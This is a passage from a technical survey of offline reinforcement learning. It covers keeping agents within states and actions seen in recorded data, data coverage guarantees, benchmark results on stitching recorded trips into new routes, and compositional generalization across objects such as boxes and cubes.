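Suppose the agent may only do things that make up at least 1/8 of the data. A planner that looks three steps ahead steps right, because three steps right are allowed and earn the most reward. From 1 and 2, the only recorded move is right. At 3, nothing the agent can do meets the limit. Looking four steps ahead would avoid this trap, but for any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues can construct data that trap the planner.

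Their remedy is to judge each action by the least familiar thing the agent will have to do later, assuming it tries its best to stay on familiar ground. If P(s, a) measures how common a state-action pair is in the data, −log P(s, a) is high for rare pairs. The function they want is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over all times t of −log P(sₜ, aₜ) ].

In the example, stepping left from 0 has a G of −log(1/8), or about 2.1, because the agent can walk to −3 and stay there forever. Stepping right has a G of −log(1/800), or about 6.7, because the agent must eventually do something rare. An agent with a limit of 2.1 therefore goes left. Because of this caution, it earns −3 on the way to −3, whereas the planner that gets trapped earns 3 on the way to 3.

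An algorithm can compute G without listing every possible future. It starts with the rarity of each pair and repeatedly applies

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min G(s′, a′) },

where s′ is the next state and the minimum runs over the actions available there. The 6.7 at position 3 passes back to 2, then to 1, and then to the step right from 0, much as Q-learning passes reward back along a route.

Kang and colleagues call G a *Lyapunov density model*. In control theory, a Lyapunov function gives each state a number, like an energy level, that engineers use to show that a system can stay near a resting point. Here that number represents unfamiliarity. If G is exact and the world is deterministic, an agent that starts with G below a chosen limit can always find an action that keeps G below it, so it never has to leave the familiar region.

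A large set of familiar states is of little use if the agent cannot stay inside it, and whether it can depends on how people collected the data. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, a system spirals away from the centre unless a controller pushes it back. They first generate data with small random pushes across the whole area. This data covers the centre and the outer parts equally well, but the common actions are too weak to stop the spiral, so the agent can stay within the densest data only in a very small region. They then generate data with a noisy controller that pushes the system towards the centre, and the agent can now stay within most of the dense region.

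Kang and colleagues tested the method on a one-legged hopping robot, a simulated moon lander and a simulated patient whose blood glucose had to stay near a target. An agent planned with a learned model of each system, either with no restriction or with one of three: a Lyapunov density model, a plain limit on rarity, or a limit on how much several learned models disagreed. When each restriction was set to its most effective level, the Lyapunov version performed best on all three tasks. The agent with no restriction rarely succeeded. Performance still depended heavily on how strict the limit was. The hopper fell over with a loose limit and hopped to its target with a moderate one. With a very strict limit, it stayed in familiar states by standing still and made no progress toward the target.

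The guarantee weakens when the algorithm must learn G from limited data, and it weakens further over time if the algorithm discounts the distant future. The guarantee also covers state-action pairs, so it is stricter than the state-constrained rule. The same calculation would work with the rarity of states alone, but the agent would then need to predict where untried actions lead.

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to worlds where chance affects the result of an action. It learns a similar function from offline data and uses it to filter trajectories that an agent imagines. Its condition for the next step uses an average over an action's possible results, which can hide a rare bad one. For example, if an action leads to a level of 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and a level of 50 in the other, the average is only about 1.5, even though a level of 50 means the agent has effectively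 left the data.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) trains an agent to return from unfamiliar states to familiar ones of high value. It also proves that, in a simple world whose states can be listed in a table, the policy that best meets its objective takes only recorded actions in recorded states, which would rule out the robot's new route through D. The method suits an agent that gets knocked off course, but the state-constrained rule is more suitable for finding a better route.

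### The end state must be in the data too

A state-constrained agent can earn a higher total reward than any recorded trajectory. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for each block it travels and gains 10 for a delivery at G. The recorded trip from A to G earned 6 points, while the route A–D–G would earn 8.

But the route cannot end in a state that is missing from the data, because the rule requires every state on the route to be in the data. Even if the reward for a delivery to C were 1,000, the robot's plans would not change. More computing power or a better estimate of reachability would not help either, because C is not among the states the agent may choose. The same limit applies in the maze, where the state-constrained agent succeeded from all 57 recorded cells partly because the star was in one of them.

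This ceiling is exact only for the theoretical rule. Under StaCQ's looser version, the agent may end near a recorded state instead of exactly in one. Hepburn and colleagues also describe an extension that counts a state as reachable if the agent can get there in two steps, even if the state in between isn't in the data. The robot could then drive B–C–F, passing through C to reach a familiar crossing, but it still could not plan to stop at C. The extension relaxes the rule for intermediate states but keeps the ceiling on end states, whereas an invention made by ordinary steps needs a new end state reached through familiar ones.

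### What the data have to cover

The ceiling has a counterpart in the theory of pessimistic offline learning, which asks how good a policy a learner can be sure of finding from a given dataset. The usual answer depends on *coverage*, a measure of how well the data represent what a policy would do. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, use a standard measure called the *concentrability coefficient*:

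C(π) = the largest value of μ_π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a) over all state-action pairs.

Here μ_π(s, a) is the share of time policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and μ_D(s, a) is that pair's share of the data. A coefficient of 1 means the two shares are equal for every pair. The coefficient is infinite if the policy ever takes an action in a state where that action never appears in the data.

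The delivery robot's logs contain six moves, so each makes up a sixth of the data. If we ignore the discount, each of the three moves on the route A–B–E–F makes up a third of the plan. That is twice its share of the data, so the coefficient is 2. We can do a similar calculation for crossings alone, counting the start and end of each trip.

| Plan | Coefficient for state-action pairs | Coefficient for states alone |
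|---|---|---|
| A–B–E–F | 2 | 2 |
| A–D–G | infinite | about 2.7 |
| A–B–C | infinite | infinite |

Ko and colleagues assume that the data cover an optimal policy, meaning that the policy's coefficient for state-action pairs is below some known number. Their problem also limits things such as risk or resource use. Given further assumptions about what the learner can represent, they prove that their algorithm finds a policy that is nearly optimal and nearly keeps to the limits. The data needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

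This already requires less of the data than some earlier methods did. Those methods had to estimate how well each policy they tried during training kept to the limits, so the data had to cover all of those policies as well as the best one. Covering even one optimal policy can still be demanding. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a policy that improves on the recorded behaviour must visit states in different proportions. If a move makes up one ten-thousandth of the data and a third of the new plan, the ratio between the two is over 3,000. The plan stays within familiar state-action pairs, but the learner needs far more data to be confident about it.

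If the best route goes through C, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. More general results for pessimistic learners have a similar limit because they compare the learner with policies that the data cover well. A learner can satisfy such a guarantee and still do much worse than a driver who knows about the customer at C. Unlike the state-constrained rule, a coverage guarantee doesn't forbid the agent to go to C, but it provides no assurance about the result.

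The route A–D–G, in the middle row of the table, shows what the state-constrained rule adds. Its coefficient for state-action pairs is infinite, so Ko and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it. The state-constrained theorem does, because the robot has seen every crossing on the way and the theorem assumes the robot knows which crossings it can drive between.

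## Do trained agents recombine what they have seen?

Trained agents do recombine recorded behaviour, but how well varies greatly with the method and the task. To measure this ability, researchers need test journeys whose start and goal never occur together in one recording. For years the field relied on a set of mazes that mostly did not meet this condition.

### Most test journeys were already in the data

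The mazes come from D4RL, the collection that Hepburn and colleagues used to test StaCQ, and its designers meant them to test stitching. An agent made the recordings by travelling from one region of each maze to goals in a few others. The tests took their starts and goals from much the same regions. Ghugare and colleagues found in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that most of the tests' pairs of start and goal already appeared in the data, so a trained agent could pass by repeating a whole journey it had seen.

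This may explain why RvS, a method that only copies recorded actions for a given goal, had often scored better than temporal-difference methods on benchmarks like this one, even though nothing in its training should allow it to stitch. The overlap also weakens the AntMaze comparison between StaCQ and IQL, because that comparison used the same collection. Those scores measure how well each method crosses a maze, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it found a route that nobody had recorded.

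The mazes had another fault. The recorded agent's direction depended largely on its position. In the top row of the smallest maze, for example, it always moved right. A policy could fit such data while ignoring the goal and then reach an unseen goal by luck, as three of the ten models did in the five-state world.

In a similar toy world with seven states, all ten of Ghugare and colleagues' models reached the unseen goal using one fixed first move. When the researchers changed the recorded behaviour so that the right first move depended on the goal, none of another ten models succeeded.

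### Ten times the data made little difference

To remove both faults, Ghugare and colleagues recorded new data in the same mazes. Their six tasks combined three layouts with either a rolling ball or a four-legged robot. Several policies collected the data, each in its own part of the maze, with a small overlap where two trips could be joined. Starts and goals were random within each part, so an agent in the top row sometimes went left and sometimes right. Each task tested two to six journeys from one part to another.

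RvS and the Decision Transformer both performed poorly. They completed some of the journeys, but the researchers attributed this to shortcuts left in the data, like the fixed first move in the toy world.

In the ball mazes, training the Decision Transformer on ten million recorded steps instead of one million barely improved its success on unseen pairs, and adding layers to the network had no effect. The theory predicts this for pairs that have zero probability in the data. However, the researchers tried this with only one method and only in these mazes, and the original network had just three layers, so the result is weak evidence about very large models.

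Goal swapping worked better. Ghugare and colleagues gave about half of the training examples a goal from another trip that passes nearby, and RvS improved on five of the six tasks. They also tried four tasks in which the agent sees only images. In one, a room contains two keys worth 1 point each, and every recorded trip collects only one key. In the test, the agent's target is 2 points. Goal swapping helped RvS on all four image tasks and the Decision Transformer on three.

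Across all ten tasks, success rose by a factor of up to 2.5. This can make the gain sound larger than it is when success starts low, since a rise from 20% to 50% is also a factor of 2.5. The method achieved this with a crude measure of which trips were nearby, the numerical distance between two states or two images. Results improved further when the researchers grouped states by the agent's position in the maze alone.

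The experiment shows that goal swapping can make up for part of what copying lacks. It compared only methods that copy, so it doesn't show that temporal-difference learning would have done better on the same recordings.

### Short trips and long journeys

A newer benchmark, OGBench, allows that comparison. Its "stitch" datasets consist of short trips, none of which reaches the test goals. In the ball mazes, for example, a recorded trip covers at most four cells, while a test journey may cross the whole maze.

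*MSPR* (Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on these datasets. In three of the tasks, the agent is a ball, a four-legged robot or a humanoid in a medium-sized maze, and it receives its exact position and movements instead of images. The table shows the average success of six of the methods on these tasks, in per cent, and their averages in the same three mazes after learning from OGBench's ordinary navigation data.

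| Method | What it learns | Ordinary data | Stitch data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned cloning | to copy the action recorded on the way to a goal | 15 | 32 |
| GCIQL, a version of IQL that takes a goal | values, by temporal-difference learning | 63 | 32 |
| Contrastive RL | values, from what each trip went on to reach | 61 | 30 |
| QRL | distances between states | 64 | 52 |
| MSPR | values, by temporal-difference learning | 73 | 61 |
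| HIQL | values, by temporal-difference learning, and subgoals | 89 | 87 |

HIQL succeeds almost as often when the recordings are short, while the success rates of GCIQL and contrastive RL fall by about half. GCIQL does no better on average than plain copying on the stitch data, which is surprising because it uses temporal-difference learning, a method that joins trips automatically when values are stored in a table. The learning rule no longer guarantees stitching when a neural network replaces the table.

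QRL has a form of stitching built in. It learns the distance from each state to every other, with the constraint that the distance from A to G can never exceed the distance from A to M plus the distance from M to G. Two short trips that meet at M therefore set an upper limit on the distance of the full trip, even if the full trip never appears in the data. QRL reached 80% in the ball maze, where distance is simple geometry, but only 18% with the humanoid.

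MSPR trains the network's representation of a state to predict the next state, the reward to come, and the next step and action on the way to a given goal. It uses no subgoals and comes second overall, but HIQL's lead is large where the body is hard to control. With the humanoid, HIQL scored 89% and MSPR 46%.

The drop from one column to the other is only a rough measure of how much the need to stitch lowers each method's score. Cloning scores higher on the short trips than on the ordinary data, so the two kinds of data must differ in more than trip length. Cloning's 32% also doesn't mean that it stitched a third of the time, because a copying agent can reach an unseen goal through a shortcut.

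Images make the task harder for most methods and shrink HIQL's lead. On two stitch datasets where a four-legged robot sees only images, HIQL reached the goal 57% of the time on average, MSPR 49%, cloning 44% and GCIQL 6%. In the larger of the two mazes, HIQL succeeded 28% of the time and cloning 24%.

### Why subgoals help

HIQL uses two policies. One picks a subgoal on the way to the final goal, and the other tries to reach that subgoal. This split helps in two ways.

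The data contain short trips, even if no trip crosses the maze. A recording of a trip across four cells holds many examples of how to get from one cell to the next. The policy that moves the agent therefore works with pairs of starts and goals much like those it trained on, and only the policy that picks subgoals has to deal with a distant goal.

Subgoals also make errors in the estimated values less harmful. In OGBench the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, so with a discount factor γ, the true value of a state d steps away is

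V(d) = −(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ).

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the goal is 200 steps away. A step in the right direction leaves 199 steps and a step in the wrong direction leaves 201. Their values differ by only 0.27. If the network's estimates are typically off by 1, the agent can hardly tell which step is better. Now suppose it compares two subgoals, one 25 steps nearer the goal and one 25 steps further away. Their values differ by 6.8, so errors of the same size will seldom make the worse subgoal look better.

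Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues say only that HIQL's lead is consistent with an advantage from subgoals. But their results include GCIVL, which is a fairly close comparison because it learns values in much the same way as HIQL but has no subgoals. GCIVL averaged 44% on the three stitch tasks, while HIQL averaged 87%.

The advantage doesn't extend to every task. In another set of tests, a robot arm had to move several cubes or press a series of buttons after learning from recordings that each showed only one such action. HIQL succeeded in only 2% of cases. It also does poorly on similar tasks when it learns from longer recordings, so stitching is probably not the only problem.

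### Starts and goals from different episodes

Subgoals can also help an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. *LeCompass* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that predicts what the agent will see after a short series of actions. A planner compares thousands of these series and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a target. But the model predicts only about 25 steps ahead, and when the goal is further away, the series that ends closest to it may not be part of any workable route.

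Their remedy is a second network that sets nearer targets. Given the last few observations and the final goal, it predicts what the situation should look like 25 steps later. The planner aims for that target, the agent acts, and the network sets a new target from the latest observations. Because each target depends on the current situation, not a fixed schedule, the agent can recover if something knocks it off course.

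Shi and colleagues took the start from one recorded episode and the goal from another, although the network had trained only on starts and goals from the same episode. In PushT the agent must push an object into place on a flat surface, and in TwoRoom it must navigate to a target area. Each test used 1,000 pairs, and the planner evaluated 9,000 candidates per plan in both conditions. The table also gives results for 500 pairs whose start and goal came from the same episode.

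| Task | Start and goal from | Success when aiming at the final goal | Success when aiming at proposed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | different episodes | 2.9% | 63.7% |
| PushT | the same episode | 5.2% | 58.1% |
| TwoRoom | different episodes | 39.1% | 60.5% |
| TwoRoom | the same episode | 14.0% | 31.2% |

The proposed targets clearly help, and the gain on PushT is too large to be an accident of a single run. The evidence about stitching is less clear. If new combinations were difficult, success should be lower for pairs from different episodes, but in TwoRoom it was almost twice as high. The planner that aimed straight at the goal also did better on those pairs, so they were probably easier to begin with.

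Another reason for caution is that even when a start and a goal come from different episodes, a single training episode may contain a similar pair, as happened with D4RL. Shi and colleagues kept the test episodes out of the training data for the network that proposes targets. But they used a ready-made world model, and there is no record of which episodes it was trained on.

The proposed targets may also be unfamiliar states, because the network generates them instead of retrieving them from the recordings. Shi and colleagues treat each target as a direction to head in, not a place the agent must reach. An agent restricted to familiar states would need a separate check on where the planner's actions lead.

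### Imagining goals on other trips

Goal swapping makes only one switch between trips and depends on a measure of which states are close. Daniel Lawson and colleagues remove both limits in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* with a model that generates goals. This *geometric horizon model* takes a state and an action and returns a state that the agent might be in later. The returned state can be one step ahead or hundreds, and the probability of each distance falls by a constant factor with every further step.

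If M(· | s, a) stands for the model's distribution over later states, the correct distribution satisfies

M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) · (the next state) + γ · M(· | s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the blended policy might take there. This is temporal-difference learning applied to places instead of rewards, since the model learns about the distant future partly from its own prediction one step later. In the example of the two logs, the model can therefore generate G as a later state for A, which gives a copying policy the missing pair.

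A model that learns so much from its own predictions also learns the errors in them. Lawson and colleagues therefore combine the two ways of learning. Their model first takes a jump of random length along a recorded trip, which involves no prediction, and uses its own prediction only from there on. They compared it with a model that learned only from later states on the same trip (Monte Carlo) and with one that used the rule above. In every case, the policy was trained by cloning, and half of its training goals came from the model. The table shows average success rates (%) on OGBench stitch tasks.

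| Source of the extra goals | Four ball mazes | Two robot mazes, from images | Three manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 29 | 13 |
| Monte Carlo model | 37 | 40 | not reported |
| Temporal-difference model | 45 | 33 | 44 |
| Combined model | 79 | 56 | 52 |
| *HIQL, for comparison* | 30 | 69 | 2 |

The combined model improves considerably on Ghugare and colleagues' goal swapping, which reached 50% in the ball mazes. The difference is greatest on long journeys. In the largest ball maze, cloning never reached the goal by itself or with goals from the Monte Carlo or temporal-difference model, but it succeeded 54% of the time with goals from the combined model.

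For the manipulation tasks, Lawson and colleagues tested the effect of short recordings directly. They cut the data so that each recording held a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, and then tested the policy on the same long tasks as before. Cloning succeeded 44% of the time when trained on the longer recordings and 13% when trained on the short ones. Adding the combined model's goals raised the success rate with short recordings to 52%, which is higher than cloning achieved with the longer recordings.

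These results come from only three training runs per method. The comparison in the ball mazes is also slightly uneven, because the combined model looked about 500 steps ahead on average, while the other two looked about 100 steps ahead. Lawson and colleagues chose the shorter range because those two models did worse with a longer one.

### Is it the learning rule or the size of the network?

Bortkiewicz and colleagues dispute the usual explanation of stitching, which is that it comes from temporal-difference learning. They trained agents to move boxes around a grid, some with temporal-difference learning and some with Monte Carlo, and tested them on combinations of starts and goals that had not occurred in training. Both kinds of agent could stitch. Temporal-difference learning did slightly better, but the choice of method mattered much less than the size of the *critic*, the network that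 estimates how good an action is. Larger critics improved performance with both methods and narrowed the gap between them.

This seems to contradict Ghugare and colleagues, who added layers to a network and saw no improvement. But the two groups enlarged different kinds of network and trained them on different kinds of data.

| | Ghugare and colleagues | Bortkiewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
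| What they enlarged | a policy that copies recorded actions | a critic that scores possible actions |
| Where the data came from | fixed recordings | the agent's own attempts during training |
| World | mazes with continuous movement | a grid with separate squares |

A copying policy gains little from a larger network. In the five-state logs, the rule "if the goal is 4, go right" fits every recorded example, and making the network larger doesn't favor a different rule. Adding the missing pairs to the training data helps even when the network stays the same size, as both goal swapping and horizon models show.

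A critic, by contrast, must score any combination of state, action and goal so that the agent can compare the scores. A Monte Carlo critic with a table of values could not link A to G, but one with a neural network may make a fair guess if it has learned that M is close to both, and a larger network may learn such relations better. In that case, the stitching comes more from how the network generalises than from the learning rule.

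The source of the data also matters. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents picked actions partly at random and kept collecting experience as they improved, so they could wander into combinations that their training tasks never required. Ghugare and colleagues' policies could not, because they learned from recorded trips that each stayed in its own part of the maze.

Together, the two studies suggest that enlarging a policy that only copies doesn't let it make the missing combinations, at least at the sizes tested, but that enlarging a critic can help an agent that gathers its own experience. Neither study tested a large critic on fixed recordings, the case that matters most for an agent kept to recorded states.

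OGBench offers some evidence on that case, though its methods differ in more than the learning rule. Contrastive RL uses a Monte Carlo critic, and GCIQL uses a temporal-difference critic. In the medium maze with a four-legged robot and image observations, contrastive RL scored 69% and GCIQL 12%. In the medium ball maze, contrastive RL scored 0% and GCIQL 27%. We would not see this pattern if either learning rule were necessary or sufficient for stitching. How a network represents states can matter as much as the learning rule. When Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues kept the temporal-difference rule and changed only the representation, average success on twelve ordinary OGBench tasks rose from 46% to 67%.

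The horizon models test the rule more cleanly because the recordings and the type of policy stay the same. In the ball mazes, temporal-difference goals scored 45% and Monte Carlo goals 37%. With images, temporal-difference goals scored 33% and Monte Carlo goals 40%, which Lawson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from one's own predictions when states are complex. Combining the two methods beat either one alone in both cases. Temporal-difference learning therefore helps on fixed data, but it works best when real recorded outcomes constrain its predictions.

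Stitching that comes from a large critic may also be harder to check. When value passes back through recorded moves, a person can look those moves up in the data, but there may be no such record of how a critic came to treat two situations as similar.

Nearly all these scores measure only whether the agent reached its goal. The agent gets the same credit whether it joined familiar trips as intended or cut through states that nobody recorded. Bortkiewicz and colleagues examined this difference and report that even temporal-difference learning can fail when a joined route leads the agent into an arrangement of boxes it has never seen.

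## When do familiar parts add up to an unfamiliar state?

In that failure, every box stood in a cell where the agent had seen boxes before, but the arrangement was new. Bortkiewicz and colleagues separate this problem from other difficulties with stitching by classing tests as closed or open. A test is *closed* if the agent can solve all of it without leaving the states its training data cover, and *open* if efficient solutions are likely to lead outside those states.

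An open test may still have a solution that stays within familiar states. In the delivery town, the robot can drive from A to F through B and E, which it has seen. But the route through B and C is just as short, so a planner that only minimises distance may choose it. Whether a test is open also depends on the data. If the robot's recordings covered all nine crossings, no route could lead outside them.

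### One box too early

In Bortkiewicz and colleagues' grid world, an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on target cells. Their Quarters test divides a 6-by-6 grid into quarters. In every training task, all the boxes start in one quarter and all the targets are in a neighbouring quarter. In the test, the targets are in the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent has seen boxes in every quarter, so the start and the goal are both familiar, but no training task required moving boxes between diagonally opposite quarters.

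The agent can solve the test with two familiar trips, moving all the boxes to a neighbouring quarter and then moving them all on to the targets. It goes wrong if it carries the first box straight to the diagonal quarter while the others are still at the start. No training task required boxes in diagonally opposite quarters at the same time, so the agent has probably never seen this arrangement.

DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, solved the test almost perfectly with one box. Its success rate fell as the researchers added boxes, reaching 0% with four. Two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the diagonal task than on their training tasks, even with one box. The researchers watched the agents and saw more failures from unseen arrangements as the number of boxes grew.

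Counting the arrangements suggests why. Suppose training visits only the arrangements its tasks require, in which all the boxes are inside two neighbouring quarters.

| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Arrangements that training requires | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 468 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 2,928 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 11,736 | 20% |

With one box, every arrangement is familiar and the test is effectively closed. With four boxes, an agent can complete training without encountering four-fifths of the arrangements. The real agents must have seen some of these, because they acted partly at random. The count also ignores the agent's position. It explains why the test gets harder with more boxes, but not why DQN's success fell to zero.

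Staying in familiar states would have taken the agent little extra work. If it carries one box at a time and each box has to go three cells across and three down, it walks about equally far with either plan. The familiar plan adds one pick-up and one drop for each box. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that agents like these need something to keep them near the states they trained on, much as offline methods keep an agent near recorded actions. In this test, a rule that keeps the agent in familiar states could make it more capable, because the rule would prevent the premature move and leave a plan that works.

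Their Few-to-Many test is closed. During training, some boxes already stand on their targets and the agent moves only the rest, whereas in the test it has to move them all. Any arrangement of boxes in the test can also occur in training, because the boxes can start anywhere on the board and the targets are part of the goal, not the state. Three boxes on a 5-by-5 grid have only 2,300 arrangements, and the agents trained for 500 million steps. After learning to move two boxes with a third already in place, four of the five methods did nearly as well when they had to move all three. The fifth, a Monte Carlo version of DQN, did poorly, which the researchers attributed to a lack of exploration.

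The two tests also differ in grid size and in how the training tasks connect, so the contrast isn't due only to one being open and the other closed. It still limits what we can conclude from Bortkiewicz and colleagues' finding that larger critics stitch better. They showed this only in Few-to-Many, so it remains unclear whether a larger critic would help an agent that has entered an unseen arrangement.

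### Nearly every state is new

The number of joint states grows very quickly with the number of boxes and cells. Three boxes on a 4-by-4 grid have 560 arrangements. Eight boxes on a 5-by-5 grid have 1,081,575, nearly two thousand times as many.

A real room has many more things that can vary. Suppose a kitchen holds 20 items, and each can be in any of five conditions, such as a pan in the cupboard, on the stove, in the sink, on the table or in use. The kitchen has 5²⁰ possible states, or about 95 trillion. A camera that recorded a different state every second for a year would capture about one in three million of them. Real kitchens spend most of their time in a small fraction of these states, so the recordings would be more useful than that figure suggests. But a rule that requires an exact match would still reject an ordinary kitchen if the salt were in a new place.

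Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant on a sheet of paper with a fly in an empty room. The ant's path crosses itself far more often than the fly's, because the fly has one more dimension to move in. The more things that can vary, the less likely an agent is to return to exactly the same state.

The strict rule forbids even the first example of stitching, the cooking robot's soup with onions and carrots. The robot needs a pot that contains both, and neither of its recordings shows one, so no reordering of the recorded states can produce it. The robot's experience helps only if having dealt with onions in a pot and carrots in a pot makes a pot with both count as familiar.

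### Swapping one ball for another

One remedy is to judge familiarity part by part. If Z₁ is the set of values that the first part of the state takes in the data, Z₂ the set for the second part, and so on up to Z_K, then the rule accepts any state in

Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_K,

which is every combination of values that the parts have taken separately. In the kitchen, the data then have to cover only 100 facts, five conditions for each of 20 items. Five well-chosen snapshots could show them all.

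After those five snapshots, however, all 95 trillion states count as familiar. If one snapshot shows an open gas tap and another shows a lit candle, a kitchen with both counts as familiar. A rule that judges familiarity part by part must therefore also limit which parts can be combined.

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, give such a condition for combining recordings. Their example is billiards, where any ball may hit any other during a game, but at most moments most balls are not touching another. If we copy one ball's motion from one recorded moment into another, the result obeys the laws of physics as long as the balls involved in the swap were not interacting with the others in either recording and do not interact with them in the new combination.

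Both checks are necessary. If the copied ball hit another ball in its original recording, it will change direction in the new one for no visible reason. If the copied ball lands in another ball's path, the two will pass through each other. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) warns about the second case, because a swap can change which parts affect each other and make the copied outcome wrong.

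When the condition holds, swapping parts can turn n recorded moments with m independent parts into nᵐ moments, so ten recorded moments of three separate balls give 1,000. Joining trips also multiplies the choices, but along a route instead of within a single moment.

Pitis and colleagues check for independence at each moment because very few things are always independent. A robot's two arms can collide, so a model that covers every situation has to include each arm's effect on the other. In most positions, though, the arms are too far apart to touch, and the robot can treat them separately.

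Parts can also share a cause without touching. For example, two boats on a river both drift with the current. If we copy one boat's motion from a day with a strong current into a recording from a calm day, that boat will drift too fast. According to *MoCoDA* (2022), the swapping method does not work when parts share causes like this. *MoCoDA* instead learns a model of how each part changes and uses it to predict what happens in the new combination. That makes more combinations usable, but each prediction is only as reliable as the model.

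### From three cubes to six

An agent can use the same idea in its own network by processing each object separately and then working out how the objects relate. In *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind to control a robot arm that moves coloured cubes to given positions. They trained it only on recordings with three cubes and then tested it with one to six. The last column of the table converts the result with exact positions into a success rate per cube, assuming that the agent succeeds or fails with each cube independently.

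| Cubes | Success with exact positions | Success with images | Implied success per cube, exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| 2 | 94% | 77% | 97% |
| 3 (as in training) | 83% | 64% | 94% |
| 4 | 65% | 38% | 90% |
| 5 | 49% | 19% | 87% |
| 6 | 26% | 10% | 80% |

Every state with four or more cubes is new to this agent, and a strict rule against unfamiliar states would forbid all of them. When given exact positions, the agent still handles four cubes about two-thirds of the time, so its experience with three cubes carries over.

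The agent's skill with individual cubes doesn't carry over completely to six cubes. If each cube were a separate problem, the agent would succeed with six about 68% of the time, but it succeeded only 26% of the time. With more cubes, the table is more crowded, the task takes longer, and the agent has more chances to disturb a cube it has already placed. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the lower success rate.

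Haramati and colleagues found that their agent's subgoals typically involve moving only one of the three cubes (1.4 on average). Another method of generating subgoals, which tends to average several possible futures, produced subgoals that involve moving almost all three. Without any subgoals, success with four cubes fell from 65% to 32%. Changing one part at a time seems to help, though these versions also differ in other ways.

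The image-based agent's subgoals occasionally show the same cube twice by mistake, once where it is now and once where it should end up. Each copy is in a familiar place, so a check of each part separately could accept the subgoal, even though one cube can't be in two places at once.

### A landmark and an offset

*Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2024) splits a state into two parts that aren't objects, a nearby familiar state called the *anchor* and the difference between the state and its anchor. Suppose a robot's data cover positions 0 to 10 on a line, and the robot is now at 12. The data include position 9 and differences of 3 between other positions. The robot's network takes the 9 and the 3 as separate inputs, so each is familiar and only their combination is new.

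The method finds anchors with a model of the world that runs backwards. The model starts from a recorded state and simulates a few steps that lead away from the data. In forward order, these steps lead from unfamiliar states back to familiar ones, and a second policy learns to follow them. When the agent reaches a new state, this policy simulates a short path back, and the last state on that path becomes the anchor.

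The theory behind this method guarantees good predictions only under certain conditions. One is that the function being learned has a form that lets the network combine what it has learned about anchors with what it has learned about differences. On the line, if the ground ends at 11, knowing about position 9 and steps of 3 doesn't reveal that 12 is past the edge. Splitting states into anchors and differences can also make too many states look familiar. If any anchor from 0 to 10 can be paired with any difference up to 10, every position up to 20 counts as familiar.

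Song and colleagues added their method to four existing offline methods and tested them on D4RL's locomotion tasks. The average score rose for all four, by 0.3 to 4.2 points, but the method helped CQL, a pessimistic learner, on 10 of 12 tasks and IQL on only 3 of 9. The choice of anchor mattered more than the decision to split, and a bad split can be much worse than none. When the researchers picked anchors with a rough search of 30 random recorded states, CQL's average fell from 61.6 to 48.4, and its score on one task fell from 95 to 16.

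### Free movement and contact

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether familiar parts are enough. They used recordings of an expert doing one task to train models that predict the results of actions, then used the models to plan for different tasks in the same world. In Push-T, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block into a fixed position. The new tasks include reaching a corner without touching the block, and pushing the block to the target but facing the opposite way.

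The researchers checked that every part of the new tasks stayed within the range of the recordings. For Push-T these parts were the agent's position, the block's position and angle, and the action. They chose tasks that combined these parts in ways that were rare or missing in the recordings. Some models received the exact positions, while others had to work them out from images. The table shows average planning success in per cent over three models with exact positions and five with images.

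| Training task | Input | Same task | New task with free movement | New task with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go from room to room | exact | 100 | 100 | none |
| Push a block into place | exact | 91 | 100 | 64 and 79 |
| Insert a peg | exact | 72 | 87 | 20 |
| Move a cube | exact | 25 | 77 | 16 |
| Go from room to room | images | 91 | 83 | none |
| Push a block into place | images | 58 | 25 | 28 and 34 |
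| Insert a peg | images | 40 | 49 | 14 |
| Move a cube | images | 41 | 45 | 35 |

With exact positions, average success stayed the same or rose on every task with free movement and fell on every task with contact. We would expect this if familiar parts are enough only when they don't affect one another. The result of a step through empty space doesn't depend on the block, but the result of a push depends on the combination of where the agent and block meet, the block's angle and the direction of the push.

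However, the free tasks are also easier, because the agent doesn't have to put an object anywhere. Nam and colleagues did not train a model on the new tasks for comparison, so planning success alone can't separate an easier task from better transfer. Their measurements of prediction error give stronger evidence. For one model with exact positions, the error of a single prediction was 1.2 times as large as in the original task when the agent had to avoid the block, and 476 times as large when it had to turn the block round. But when a robot arm had to move around without disturbing a cube, the same model planned successfully 95% of the time, even though its error was 14 times as large as in the original task. In open space many routes lead to the goal, so a planner can tolerate some error.

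When the model works from images, even free movement can fail. Average success was less than half as high at avoiding the block as at pushing it, and one model's success rate fell from 43% to zero. A new combination of familiar positions can produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the model may then get the objects' positions wrong before it predicts anything.

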